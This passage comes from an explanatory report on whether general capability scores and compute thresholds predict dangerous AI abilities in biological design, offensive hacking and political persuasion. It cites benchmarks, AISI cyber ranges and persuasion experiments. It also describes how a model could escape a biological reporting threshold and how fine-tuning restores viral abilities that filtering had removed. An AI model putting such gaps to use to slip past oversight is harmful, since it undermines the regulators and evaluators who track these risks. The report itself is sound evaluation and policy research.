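Training compute does at least exist for every model. Evo 2 has 40 billion parameters and learned from about nine trillion letters of DNA. If each letter counts as one token, the formula from the section on compute gives:

6 × (4 × 10¹⁰) × (9 × 10¹²) ≈ 2.2 × 10²⁴ FLOP

This is only a rough estimate, because the formula is for ordinary language models and Evo 2 has a somewhat different design. EvolutionaryScale reported about 10²⁴ FLOP for the largest version of its ESM3 model. Rivera (2025), in *Risk Mitigation for Biological Design Tools*, gives figures for AlphaFold 3 and RFdiffusion. Epoch AI's *Biological Sequence Models in the Context of the AI Directives* gives one for xTrimoPGLM-100B, a large Chinese protein model from 2023.

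| Model | Training compute (FLOP) | Share of the EU's 10²⁵ threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Evo 2 | 2.2 × 10²⁴ | 22% |
| ESM3, largest version | 1 × 10²⁴ | 10% |
| xTrimoPGLM-100B | 6 × 10²³ | 6% |
| AlphaFold 3 | 1.4 × 10²³ | 1.4% |
| RFdiffusion | 2.1 × 10²⁰ | 0.002% |

None of these models used 10²⁵ operations in training, let alone 10²⁶. A single Nvidia A100 chip could train RFdiffusion in about eight days at full speed, or in about three weeks at a more realistic 40%.

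Even among recent models, the largest biology-specific training runs still use about a hundred times less compute than frontier runs. Epoch AI's *Expanding our analysis of biological AI models* covers 1,196 models released since September 2024, some of them general language models. Compute estimates are available for only a small subset and range from 10¹⁷ to 10²⁴ FLOP.

### The 10²³ threshold

In October 2023 President Biden signed an executive order that set a lower reporting threshold for biological models than for other AI models. Developers had to report to the government on their plans, their security and their tests for dangerous capabilities if a model took more than 10²⁶ operations to train, or more than 10²³ if it was trained primarily on biological sequence data. Both thresholds were to apply until the Commerce Department defined which models were covered.

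The order did not explain why it set the biological threshold a thousand times lower, but a single threshold of 10²⁶ would have missed every biological model Epoch AI had found at the time. The largest, xTrimoPGLM-100B, was about 170 times below it. A lower threshold also makes sense because protein models train only on biological data, while language models train mostly on other data.

At first the 10²³ threshold would have caught very little. xTrimoPGLM-100B exceeded it by a factor of six, but a Chinese university and a Chinese company had trained that model. More than a dozen other models were within a factor of ten of the threshold. In *Announcing expanded biology AI coverage*, Villalobos and Atanasov found that growth in the compute used for biological models was rapid from 2017 to 2021 and then slowed notably. The average growth of eight- to tenfold a year therefore suggested that models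 of that class would pass the threshold sooner than the recent pace did. AlphaFold 3, ESM3 and Evo 2 later exceeded 10²³.

The word "primarily" left a large gap. Epoch AI points out that a language model trained with 10²⁵ FLOP is typically trained on around ten trillion tokens, while public databases hold about seven billion protein sequences. If each sequence had 200 letters, they would come to 1.4 trillion tokens, or 14% of the training data. A developer could therefore train a model on every known protein without having to report it, because the model would use less than 10²⁶ FLOP and its training data would not be primarily biological. Such a model might match or outperform smaller, purely biological models that did have to be reported.

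President Trump revoked the order in January 2025. As of October 2026, no other federal compute threshold for biological models seems to have replaced it. American lawmakers have turned instead to the companies that make DNA to order. Teran (2026), in *AIxBio Horizon Scan*, describes a bipartisan Senate bill from February 2026 that would require these companies to screen orders and check who their customers are. Screening applies to every order, whichever model produced the design, so nobody has to decide in advance which models are dangerous. But the bill relies on comparing orders with known dangerous sequences, and AI tools can design sequences that work but don't resemble any of them.

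### Compute or capability?

In the report, written for the Engineering Biology Research Consortium, an American non-profit, Rivera argues that policymakers should stop using compute thresholds for biological models. The main evidence is a comparison of AlphaFold 3, which predicts the shapes of proteins, with RFdiffusion, which designs new ones. Designing proteins could be more hazardous than predicting their shapes, yet the order would have covered AlphaFold 3 but not RFdiffusion, which took about 640 times less compute.

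This shows that compute is a poor way to compare models that do different jobs, but it leaves open whether extra compute improves models that do the same job. Rivera's other example is more relevant to that question. ProteinGym is a public set of benchmarks for predicting how mutations affect proteins. GEMME, a simple model with only a handful of parameters, came tenth out of 72 on it, ahead of some much larger protein language models.

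Rivera would prefer thresholds based on dangerous capabilities, such as inferring from a pathogen's genome how easily it spreads, or generating genomes for new viruses that can replicate. Under this proposal, the American testing centre CAISI would work with biologists to define these capabilities and design the tests. But Rivera accepts that few good tests exist yet. Developers usually report how well a model's ranking of proteins matches laboratory results, which is hard to translate into a level of risk. A single test also can't cover all biological models, because their inputs and outputs differ so much. The most direct test of whether a model can design a dangerous virus would be to build the virus, so evaluators have to use harmless substitutes.

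The best argument for keeping a compute threshold is that regulators could apply it now. Epoch AI found that only 2.3% of the models in its survey reported any risk-related evaluation, and 68% of those were frontier language models. Only about nine other models, out of more than a thousand surveyed, reported one. Universities develop most biological models and often couldn't afford elaborate testing, but any developer can count the operations used to train a model. Rivera concedes that compute is much easier to measure than risk.

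Compute is also a more informative indicator within some families of models. Protein language models, which learn from sequences as text models do, have benefited greatly from scale, according to Epoch AI. xTrimoPGLM-100B outperformed Meta's smaller ESM2-15B on most benchmark tasks. Large models of this kind also serve as a base for others, since about one in five models in the later survey is a fine-tuned version of an existing one.

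However, the argument works only for large sequence models, and imperfectly even for them. ESM-2, by far the most common base model, seems to have been trained with just under 10²³ operations. Teran reports that purpose-built tools still outperform large biological models on specific tasks. In one comparison, general DNA models were worse than specialised ones at predicting how active a gene is, although fine-tuning might close the gap. A threshold low enough to include RFdiffusion would have to be around 2 × 10²⁰ operations, which a university group can reach with one chip. A threshold of 10²³ is an easy way to keep a register of large sequence models, but it misses too many dangerous biological tools to work as a first filter for them.

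### Why training data may matter more

Compute is a weaker guide for specialised biological models partly because developers are short of good data. Epoch AI judges that data availability and quality limit progress in biological AI more than compute does, and that compute may matter even less for abilities related to misuse. *We need more empirical research on biological AI model safety*, a forum post, likewise describes the gains from scale as modest or inconsistent. More compute can't replace data that hasn't been collected. For example, viral proteins account for only about 2% of the entries in UniProtKB, one of the main protein databases.

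Developers have tested how much training data matters by leaving some of it out. EvolutionaryScale removed viral proteins and other worrying sequences from the training data of ESM3-open, the version it released to the public. Rivera compares this model with a small version of ESM3 trained on unfiltered data. The filtered model was much worse at predicting how mutations affect viruses, but almost as good overall. The two would have scored about the same on a general measure of protein modelling, although the unfiltered one was considerably more useful for work on viruses. The Arc Institute also left viruses that infect humans out of Evo 2's training data, and the model performs poorly on tasks involving them.

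Excluding data from a model's training doesn't necessarily prevent it from gaining the related abilities later. Anyone can download Evo 2 and train it further. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* describes a study in which researchers fine-tuned Evo 2 on viruses that infect humans, after which it had a modest ability to identify coronavirus variants that evade immunity. This ability falls well short of designing a virus, but the developers had tried to exclude it. Some of the excluded knowledge may have been in the model all along, since Scale AI and its research partners found that such knowledge can persist in a filtered model. Fine-tuning takes so little compute that Evo 2's total would still be about 2.2 × 10²⁴ FLOP after its abilities had changed.

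It is also unclear how much a model can learn about human viruses from data on other organisms. They all share common ancestry, so patterns from one group may carry over to another. Restricting the small part of the public databases that contains pathogen data could reduce the risk with little effect on other research if dangerous abilities come mostly from that data, but it would achieve little if a model can learn the same abilities from distantly related organisms.

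Training a model on data from viruses that infect humans could itself trigger screening. Developers know before training starts whether they will use such data, just as they know how much compute they will use, and the data is more closely related to the hazard. But outsiders would often be unable to check this, because developers share the training data for only 46% of the models in Epoch AI's survey, and companies increasingly rely on private datasets. Somebody would also have to check again after each round of fine-tuning. Restricting access to the data avoids some of these problems. In Axios' *A roadmap for safeguarding against AI bioweapons* (2026), Guerra, a RAND researcher, proposes tiers of access that would reserve the datasets most open to misuse for legitimate scientists.

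### Rating tools one by one

The most thorough alternative to a general indicator so far is the Global Risk Index, by RAND Europe and the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank. The two organisations identified more than 1,100 biological tools, chose 57 of the most advanced, and rated each by what it could contribute to misuse, how mature it is and how easily people can get it. RAND's *Risk Index Observatory (RIO) for AI Biological Tools* reports that 13 tools were rated red, which indicates high concern, and 15 amber, which calls for case-by-case follow-up. Several of the red tools can predict mutations that might help a pandemic pathogen evade immunity.

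Eight of the 13 red tools are fully open source, and the assessment found no correlation between a tool's potential for misuse and its accessibility. *Global Risk Index AI-Enabled Biological Tools* (Zakaria, 2026) adds that many such tools need only modest computing resources, so export controls on chips may not slow their spread.

Like a screening trigger, the index helps evaluators choose which tools to examine more closely, but it also uses information about what each tool does. A red rating doesn't prove that a tool is dangerous. The index takes far more expert time than looking up a FLOP count, and it goes out of date. Most of the 57 tools had appeared within 18 months of the research. RAND is now building an observatory that would search for new tools automatically and help experts decide which to review first.

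### Agents that use the tools

Specialised models are usually hard to operate because the user has to choose the right one, install it, prepare the data and interpret the output. A language-model agent can do some of this work, so its general ability can affect how easily people use specialised models.

Lee, Worland and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLM Agents Select and Engage with Biological Tools?*, tested seven language models as agents. Many scored close to 80% when asked which tool performs a given function, but all did worse when they had to choose one for a realistic biological project. The researchers then had the agents operate ESM3 and EVEscape. EVEscape predicts how viral mutations affect recognition by the immune system. The agents could run both tools, but most couldn't do so consistently. They often failed because they mishandled data or made mistakes while working on their own,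 and giving them more biological detail didn't reliably help.

General progress in coding and computer work should reduce these weaknesses, so a general index may help forecast how well agents will operate biological tools. It can't show what the tools themselves will produce. Lee and colleagues deliberately checked whether the agents carried out the right steps, not whether the proteins designed with ESM3 would work.

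An agent's chance of producing a working design depends on both its skill with the design tool and the quality of the tool. Suppose an agent operates the tool correctly in 20% of attempts, and one in ten of the tool's designs works. Then 2% of attempts produce a working design. If a better agent operates the tool correctly in 80% of attempts, the figure rises to 8%. If a new version of the tool then gets half of its designs right, the figure rises to 40%, although the agent and its general score haven't changed. Design tools do improve. RFdiffusion3, released as open-source software in December 2025, is about ten times faster than its predecessor and does work that used to require several separate models.

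The Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier AI Agents and Biological Tools* recommends testing agents and tools together, because the combination may have capabilities that testing either one alone would miss. *Agentic BAIM-LLM Evaluation (ABLE)* is an early benchmark of this kind, in which an agent has to use models such as AlphaFold 3 to redesign a protein. Covering every combination would take many tests, since seven agents and the 57 tools in the Global Risk Index make 399 pairs, not counting projects that need several tools at once.

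Companies are already selling such combinations. In April 2026 OpenAI released GPT-Rosalind, a model for biology and drug discovery, to selected organisations. According to Teran, it comes with a plug-in that connects to more than 50 scientific tools and data sources. The Frontier Model Forum warns that agents could also increasingly use published papers and open-source software to rebuild tools that developers have kept private. A rise in general ability could then increase the number of specialised models in circulation, including some that no regulator has listed.

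## Do general scores track offensive cyber ability?

Software can check whether a hacking attempt succeeded, so there are enough results to examine whether hacking scores rise with general ability and whether they ever depart from that trend. The best-known possible exception is Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced in April 2026.

### Seven months ahead of the trend

Two months later, Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) combined the public test results from about fifteen families of benchmarks into a Cyber ECI, fitted in much the same way as the other domain indices. Most of the benchmarks measure how well a model can build an exploit, which uses a software flaw to make a program do something its owner did not permit. Some are short puzzles, others are simulated company networks, and only one is explicitly about defence.

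Epoch AI had to use some judgement to combine the scores. ExploitGym, for example, contains 898 real flaws, but its makers estimate that only 60% to 70% can be exploited in the way the test requires. Epoch AI therefore treated 65%, or about 584 flaws, as a perfect score, so a model that exploited 292 flaws would score 50% rather than 33%. Any ceiling of 50% or more gives nearly the same result. Many of the other scores came from developers' own reports, and Epoch AI read some of them off published charts.

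The fifteen families seem to be the same collection as the 34 cyber benchmarks on Epoch AI's method page. The numbers match if we count each of AISI's four difficulty levels and two simulated networks, both versions of OpenAI's puzzle test, and each of OpenAI's 15 private network simulations as a separate benchmark. In that case, OpenAI's simulations make up 44% of the benchmarks. Mythos has no scores on these simulations, so they provide no direct evidence about it, and its comparison with OpenAI's models rests on far fewer shared tests than the total suggests.

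The Cyber ECI had risen in a roughly straight line since early 2025. Mythos Preview was about 7 months ahead of that line (90% interval 3 to 13 months), and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was about 3 months ahead (1 to 5 months).

The Cyber ECI rises at the same overall pace as the general index, 14 points a year, so seven months corresponds to about 8 points. In the invented virology example, a regulator who began testing when a model had a 5% chance of being dangerous had about eight months before the chance reached 50%. A surprise as large as Mythos would have taken nearly all of that time, and one at the top of the interval would have exceeded it by five months.

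Some people saw no jump with Mythos, pointing out that GPT-5.5 did about as well on a range of tests. According to gentic.news, AISI found that GPT-5.5 solved 71.4% of its expert-level puzzles and Mythos 68.6%, compared with 52.4% for GPT-5.4 and 48.6% for Claude Opus 4.7. Epoch AI gives two reasons for the disagreement. Some of the tests were run on an early checkpoint of Mythos (a copy saved during development), which was close to GPT-5.5. The version that Anthropic gave its partners in April was much stronger. Many of the tests were also nearly saturated, so they could not measure how much stronger it was. The gap became obvious only on newer and harder benchmarks such as ExploitBench and ExploitGym.

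The difference between the two checkpoints matters for any rule that identifies models by name. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* warns that a later version of the same model can change the institute's estimates of what frontier models can do. A regulator with one general score on record for "Mythos Preview" would not have known which version it described.

### Was its general ability ahead as well?

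Mythos's seven-month lead is relative to the trend in earlier models' hacking scores, not to what its general ability would predict. If its general ability was also ahead of trend, its lead over that prediction is smaller.

Dean Ball remarked that Mythos was "right about on trend" for its size and computing power, but it could still be well ahead of the trend in capability over time if Anthropic trained a larger model than usual.

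Anthropic's own figures suggest that it was. The company keeps an internal version of the ECI, which covers about 300 models and hundreds of benchmarks, most of them private. *Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)*, a set of notes on the system card that Anthropic published for Mythos Preview, gives the results. Anthropic split the trend at an earlier model, fitted a straight line to each part and compared the two slopes. It tried this with three different models as the breakpoint:

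| Breakpoint | Points a year before | Points a year after | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 14.8 | 29.6 | 2.00 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 15.5 | 28.8 | 1.86 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 15.7 | 67.4 | 4.28 |

These slopes give a rough estimate of how far ahead of the old pace Mythos was in general ability. Opus 4.6 came out in February, about two months before Mythos. Two months at 67.4 points a year adds about 11 points, while the old pace would have added fewer than 3. The difference of 8 or 9 points equals six or seven months of progress at the old pace. If the break comes at Opus 4.5 (November 2025), the same calculation gives a lead of about four months.

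On these figures, Mythos's hacking ability was zero to three months ahead of its general ability, not seven, though both ends of that range are uncertain. The last row of the table depends almost entirely on Mythos, and most of the benchmarks were too easy to measure its ability precisely. Anthropic's internal scores are also not directly comparable with the public ones. But the Cyber ECI's interval of 3 to 13 months is wide too, so the public evidence doesn't settle whether hacking ability rose faster than general ability or both rose sharply together.

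AISI leans towards the second explanation. According to gentic.news, it warned that cyber ability is emerging from general gains in AI. Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* reports that AISI also judged that the recent gains are not limited to one family of models. Within weeks of each other, two rival companies produced models that were unusually good at hacking. One would expect this if better reasoning and longer independent work improve hacking along with everything else, but also if both companies had decided to train harder on security work. It therefore doesn't rule out the contingent world described earlier, in which separate abilities rise together because developers work on all of them.

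A regulator who watched only the general score would still have picked Mythos for testing, but could not have known from the score which danger to prepare for. Any cut-off low enough to include the previous frontier models would also have included Mythos, provided it had a score (the early checkpoint has no general ECI). The same cut-off would have included Opus 4.6 and its competitors, and would not have distinguished Mythos as the model that would alarm banks and governments. Anthropic's internal index bent upwards, but only once the model existed, and the bend could equally have come from gains in mathematics.

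### Finding flaws and exploiting them

Cyber ability combines skills that don't necessarily improve together. Epoch AI separates discovery, which means finding a flaw in software, from exploit development, which means making use of a known flaw. An attacker who doesn't already know of a flaw needs both. Epoch AI finds that Mythos was a major advance in exploit development, but that its advantage in discovery is unclear.

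Several tests of exploit ability still separate the leading models. In Anthropic's own analysis, earlier models could rarely exploit a flaw to run code of their choice on the target, while Mythos often could. On CyScenarioBench, which requires a model to complete an operation from start to finish, Mythos Preview succeeded in 29.2% of runs and Claude Opus 4.8 in 16.6%. Google's Gemini 3 Pro and Meta's Muse Spark both scored 0%. Mythos 5 followed in June with a modest improvement to 36.7%.

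The best models have saturated every public benchmark for finding flaws in source code. The nearest substitute is a private test in which Anthropic's models look for flaws and try to exploit them, with a crash as the lowest grade of success. Mythos 5 caused a crash in 80% of cases, Mythos Preview in 76.7% and Opus 4.8 in 61.5%. These results suggest some improvement, but the test doesn't separate finding flaws from exploiting them.

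Epoch AI tracked how many high-severity and critical flaws 21 notable organisations reported (*The Epoch Brief*, 2026). Reports were 142% above the 2025 baseline in April and 262% above it in May. In June they reached about 1,500, more than 3.5 times the highest monthly total before Mythos.

Some of this may be due to higher spending rather than a better model. Anthropic had committed up to $100 million in credits to Project Glasswing, a programme in which selected organisations used Mythos to search their own software for flaws. If an older model finds one flaw for every $1,000 of searching, it will find many more with ten times the budget. Separating the two effects would require running an older model on the same code with the same budget.

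Some evidence suggests that older and smaller models were already good at finding software flaws. The startup AISLE claims that even some small open models can recognise several of the flaws Anthropic used to demonstrate Mythos's abilities. If that is right, the knowledge needed to recognise these flaws was widely available before Mythos. However, recognising a flaw in code that somebody has already picked out is much easier than finding it among millions of lines, so AISLE's claim doesn't show that small models could have found these flaws on their own.

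The other comes from curl, a widely used data-transfer tool and one of the most heavily audited pieces of software in the world. Its maintainers had reportedly already run several AI scanners on it. Mythos reported five problems, but four were false alarms and the fifth was a low-severity flaw. The lead maintainer saw no evidence that Mythos found issues to a "higher or more advanced degree" than the earlier tools. Epoch AI infers that those tools had already found everything Mythos would have found.

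That inference may be too strong, because curl resembles a saturated benchmark. Careful people and several scanners have already gone over the code, so few flaws may be left, and in that case even a far better tool would find almost nothing. The result shows that older tools had done well on curl, but it gives little idea of how Mythos compares with them on most software, which nobody has examined so closely.

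Mythos does seem to help with discovery by sorting real flaws from imaginary ones. Cloudflare, one of the Glasswing partners, said the model raised few false alarms, as did curl's maintainers. This is partly because a model that can build an exploit can check whether the flaw is real. Mozilla, another partner, rated Mythos as good as elite security researchers, though the model found no entirely new kinds of flaw. The partners received free credits from Anthropic, so they are not neutral.

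A jump in only one of the two skills can still greatly increase the danger. Suppose a model finds a usable flaw in 60% of targets and can exploit 5% of the flaws it finds, so it succeeds against 3% of targets. If exploitation improves to 40% and discovery doesn't change, it succeeds against 24%, eight times as many. An index that averaged the two skills would show a much smaller change. The Cyber ECI avoids understating a jump in exploitation because its benchmarks mostly measure exploits, but for the same reason it would probably miss a jump in discovery.

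### How fast do cyber time horizons grow?

AISI measures hacking ability with a cyber time horizon. It works like METR's time horizon, but the tasks are self-contained exercises in finding and exploiting weaknesses, and the model has to succeed 80% of the time instead of 50%. Claude Sonnet 4.5, for example, has a horizon of 16 minutes, measured by how long the tasks take an expert. AISI limits each model to 2.5 million tokens per task to keep results comparable over time.

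In November 2025 AISI estimated that the horizon doubled every eight months. Britain's Department for Science, Innovation & Technology repeated that figure in *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*. By February 2026 AISI had revised the estimate to 4.7 months, counting from late 2024. The revision raised the implied annual growth in the horizon from 2.8-fold to 5.9-fold.

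The general measures were rising at almost the same pace as the revised estimate. At 14 ECI points a year and roughly five points per doubling of METR's time horizon, the general index's pace works out as:

12 months × 5 / 14 ≈ 4.3 months per doubling

AISI calculates that METR's results for software tasks imply a doubling every 4.2 months. Leaving out any one model moves AISI's cyber estimate to between 4.1 and 5.0 months, so the three rates are indistinguishable. Until early 2026, therefore, the assumption that hacking ability would keep pace with general ability would have been about right. It would have been closer to the revised figure than AISI's November estimate, which was based on direct measurements of hacking ability.

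Hacking overlaps heavily with programming, which is a large part of what the general measures test, so the similar growth rates are not very surprising. The comparison also covers only growth rates, and two abilities can double equally often even if some models are far better at one than the other.

Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then substantially exceeded both of AISI's trends. The suite has too few difficult tasks to measure by how much. Its longest task takes an expert 12 hours, and only six take eight hours or more. Mythos solved all six on every attempt. GPT-5.5 did the same on five, and on the sixth once AISI removed the token limit. AISI says it is unclear whether the two models are an isolated break from the trend or the start of a faster one.

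Including Mythos shortened the doubling time in METR's broader software trend only slightly, from 4.2 to 4.0 months. This is weak evidence that Mythos was more unusual at hacking than at software in general, because one extra model can't change a fitted trend much.

The horizon also depends partly on guesses about how long the tasks take people. AISI timed experts on just over a third of the tasks and relied on estimates for the rest. It has few timings for the six longest tasks, which have the most influence on the horizons estimated for the newest models.

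### From single tasks to whole networks

AISI's simulated networks, which it calls cyber ranges, require a model to plan and carry out a long series of steps. The best known is The Last Ones, a 32-step attack on a small corporate network that would take a human expert about 20 hours. According to *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* (2026), Claude Opus 4.6 completed 16 steps on average. The first version of Mythos Preview that AISI tested averaged 22 steps and was the first model to complete all 32.

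The table shows how often each model completed The Last Ones and a second range, Cooling Tower:

| Model | The Last Ones | Cooling Tower |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | none | none |
| Claude Mythos Preview, earlier version | 3 of 10 | none |
| GPT-5.5 | 3 of 10 | none |
| Claude Mythos Preview, newer version | 6 of 10 | 3 of 10 |

Here a moderate rise in the average number of steps completed, from 16 to 22, came with a jump in complete attacks from zero to three in ten. This is the effect described earlier for tasks in which every step has to succeed. A count of completed attacks would have shown no progress until April 2026, even though the average number of steps was rising steadily.

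Ten attempts are too few to rank models precisely. A model that succeeds in three of ten attempts could have a true success rate anywhere from 7% to 65%, and for six successes the range is 26% to 88%. The newer version of Mythos may therefore be no better at The Last Ones than the earlier version, although its success on Cooling Tower makes that less likely.

The networks were also undefended, and the models started with access that a real attacker would first have to obtain, so the counts probably overstate how well the models would do against a company with a security team. But they probably understate what the models could do in these networks, because AISI limited each run to 100 million tokens and found that performance would probably have kept improving with more, especially for recent models.

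### GPT-6 Astra and its successor

The Cyber ECI result dates from June 2026. In September, OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI calls it a significant step up in cyber capabilities and places it at the Critical level of its own safety framework. Astra is a useful second case because it can be compared with GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI's previous leading model for cyber work, on both general and hacking tests.

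The general comparison between Astra and GPT-5.6 Sol depends on the version of the index. OODA Loop's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on Artificial Analysis benchmarks* relays an early result in which Astra performed about as well as Sol on Artificial Analysis's general index. A few days later, Artificial Analysis (2026) changed the selection of tests in the index and put Astra 6 points ahead, although neither model had changed.

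Under either version, the hacking results look more dramatic. The security company Irregular ran both models on FrontierCyber, a set of 226 challenges based on real systems. GPT-5.6 Sol solved 34 of them and Astra solved 86, according to Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*. The ECI formula can translate that into points on a capability scale:

log-odds of 38% − log-odds of 15% = −0.49 − (−1.73) = 1.24

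If FrontierCyber's slope were as steep as ARC-AGI's (0.21), Astra would be about 6 points ahead; if it were as shallow as WeirdML's (0.08), about 16. The frontier normally gains about 3.5 points in the roughly three months between the two releases, so even the lower estimate puts Astra's lead in hacking well above the usual pace. That lead might still be in line with Astra's gain in general ability, because the 6 points on Artificial Analysis's index are on a different scale and can't be compared directly.

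OpenAI reports that Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, compared with 78.5% for GPT-5.6 Sol. This score is one of the least reliable because ExploitBench consists of 41 known flaws in a web browser's software, and a model may have read about some of them during training. noze's *GPT-6 Astra* reports that the score fell to 39% on a benchmark rebuilt without historical flaws. The new tasks may also be harder, so the fall doesn't show how much of the original score came from memory. A regulator comparing the general index with Astra's cyber score would get a very different residual using the 100% than using the 39%.

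The clearest jump came on a new AISI range called Zero Energy. AISI spent five months building it as a hardened company network with no deliberately planted route to the goal. AISI predicted that no model released in 2026 would solve it, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*, but on 1 December it announced that two had. Mathur's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* reports that GPT-6 Astra succeeded in all 11 of its completed runs and its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, in all 12. GPT-5.6 Sol never succeeded, although it had done better than any other model on The Last Ones.

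The typical successful run also became much faster and cheaper between the two Astra models. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) gives a median of 42.6 hours and $429 for GPT-6 Astra, and 15.4 hours and $168 for GPT-6.2 Astra. A score that records only success or failure would be the same for both models.

Several things made the test easier than a real attack. AISI had switched off the models' safeguards, nobody was watching the network or responding to alarms, and one standard Windows protection was off because it didn't work well in the simulation. A configuration mistake also let the models reach internal systems from the start. Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities* reports that the National Cyber Security Centre, the British government's cyber defence agency, said the result does not prove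 AI can reliably break into any hardened organisation. The agency also said the simulated network may be more secure than many real ones. None of these caveats explains the gap between GPT-5.6 Sol and the Astra models, unless GPT-5.6 Sol somehow didn't benefit from the configuration mistake.

AISI tests models' hacking ability directly, with early access to the models and its own specialists. The Romanian news site cursdeguvernare.ro reports in *2 modele OpenAI au compromis autonom „Zero Energy* that cyber progress in 2026 still outpaced AISI's forecasts, even though AISI kept raising them. AISI could learn from its tests what each model could do once it had the model, which no general score could have shown, but it could not use them to predict the next jump in ability.

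### What open models show

Open-weight models provide another check on whether one number can represent hacking ability. AISI's estimate that they trail the best closed models by four to seven months comes from comparing two of them, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, with older closed models on two kinds of test. The Decoder's *Open-weight models now match frontier cyber performance from just four months ago* gives the details:

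| Open model | Closed model it matched on 70 short tasks | Result on The Last Ones |
|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 | Claude Opus 4.6 | About level with Claude Opus 4.5 |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | Claude Opus 4.5 | Below Claude Sonnet 4.5 |

Both open models did worse on the long attack than their short-task results suggest. GLM-5.2 lags by about four months on the short tasks and seven on the range. AISI treats the range as weaker evidence because it involves fewer scenarios. AISI also can't tell whether a model fails there because it lacks hacking skill or because it loses track of a long plan. If planning is the problem, a general measure of long independent work, such as METR's, might predict range results better than a set of short hacking tasks.

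The lag also varies by ability and period, so four to seven months is not a fixed delay. AISI says its result does not predict whether open models will reproduce the more recent jumps by Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5. It later said that open models with abilities comparable to the Astra models may appear in 2027, according to Fakti.bg's *OpenAI model solves Britain's toughest cyber test*. Adding four to seven months to Astra's release date gives January to April 2027, but this assumes open developers can copy a sudden jump as quickly as they have copied gradual progress.

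## Do general scores track persuasive power?

Software can check whether an exploit works, but testing whether an argument persuades people requires human subjects. Persuasion researchers therefore recruit thousands of participants, usually paid online workers, and measure whether a model changes what they think or do. These experiments are slow and expensive, but unlike most biology and cyber tests, they measure an effect on real people.

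### What researchers measure

Researchers usually measure persuasive power as a change in stated attitude. Participants rate how far they agree with a political statement, from 0 to 100. The researchers randomly assign some of them to a persuasive conversation with a model, while a control group has a neutral chat or none, and then everyone rates the statement again. If the persuaded group ends up at 59 on average and the control group at 50, the effect is 9 points. That could mean everyone moved 9 points, or that 18% of people moved 50 points and the rest didn't move.

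Other experiments measure behaviour, such as whether people give part of their payment to charity. Some have models compete against human persuaders on the same task.

None of these measures has an agreed danger level. The size of a shift alone doesn't show whether anyone was harmed, since a 9-point shift may be welcome if a vaccination campaign causes it but alarming if a foreign government does. The size also depends on who takes part. In the largest study described below, the average effect was 9.4 points among all participants and 15.2 among those who initially disagreed, so whether a model exceeds a fixed limit could depend on whom the testers recruited. Companies and regulators also disagree on whether to track the risk. OpenAI has dropped persuasion from its tracked categories, while the EU's Code of Practice and Google's safety framework cover manipulation.

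### Single messages

The simplest experiments give people one message to read. In *Evidence of a log scaling law for political persuasion with large language models*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2024) had 24 models of very different sizes write 720 short arguments on ten American political issues. They fine-tuned all the open models in the same way so that differences in training would not distort the comparison. Then 25,982 American adults gave their opinions after reading a model's message, a message by a human researcher, or nothing.

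A model of average size for the group, with about 38 billion parameters, moved readers by 5.8 points. Each one-unit increase in the natural logarithm of the parameter count added 1.26 points, so the gain from ten times as many parameters was:

1.26 × ln(10) ≈ 2.9 points

Going from 1 billion to 10 billion parameters adds as much persuasive power as going from 10 billion to 100 billion, although the second step takes ten times as many extra parameters. Claude 3 Opus and GPT-4 Turbo, the strongest models in the study, were not significantly more persuasive than a Qwen model with 7 billion parameters. No model significantly outperformed the human researchers.

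Other abilities also tend to show these flattening returns. Each further gain takes a multiplication of resources, and developers have kept multiplying them. The stronger evidence for a ceiling is that larger models seem to have been more persuasive because they were better at completing the basic task. Hackenburg and colleagues scored each model out of 3 for task completion, meaning whether its messages were readable, stayed on the topic and argued for the right side. Models that scored 2 or less persuaded nobody. Once the researchers adjusted for this score, the effect of size shrank towards zero and was no longer statistically significant. The leading models already had perfect scores, so making them larger could not improve them further in this respect.

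The researchers had not planned this analysis in advance, and a non-significant effect can still be real. Task completion is also a very basic general ability, so the result suggests that general ability matters a great deal until a model can write a coherent argument, and much less after that.

### Conversations

A chatbot can also answer objections, which a single message can't do. Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025), in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, ran three experiments in which 76,977 British adults talked with one of 19 models about one of 707 political issues. The conversations lasted nine minutes on average. A conversation with GPT-4.5 moved people 3.6 points more than a 200-word message by the same model. A month after people talked to GPT-4o, 36% to 42% of the original effect remained.

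Across 17 models without special training in persuasion, each tenfold increase in training compute went with a gain of 1.59 points (95% interval 1.07 to 2.13). The compute used in the largest training runs grows about fourfold a year, which on this line gives:

1.59 × log₁₀(4) ≈ 0.96 points a year

That is slow growth compared with the 10.6 points that Hackenburg and colleagues give as the baseline for frontier models in the *Science* version.

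The relationship was clearest among open models that the researchers had fine-tuned in the same way, where the gain was 1.83 points per tenfold increase. Among models that companies had tuned by their own methods, it was only 0.32 points, with an interval from −1.18 to 1.85. That interval is too wide to rule out a normal effect of compute, but the difference between the two groups was statistically significant. A regulator mostly has to deal with models that companies have tuned themselves, and for those, compute was a poor guide to persuasiveness:

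| Model | Estimated training compute (FLOP) | Persuasive effect (points) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, March 2025 version | 3.8 × 10²⁵ | 11.76 |
| GPT-4.5 | 2.1 × 10²⁶ | 10.51 |
| Grok 3 | 4.6 × 10²⁶ | 9.05 |
| GPT-4o, August 2024 version | 3.8 × 10²⁵ | 8.62 |

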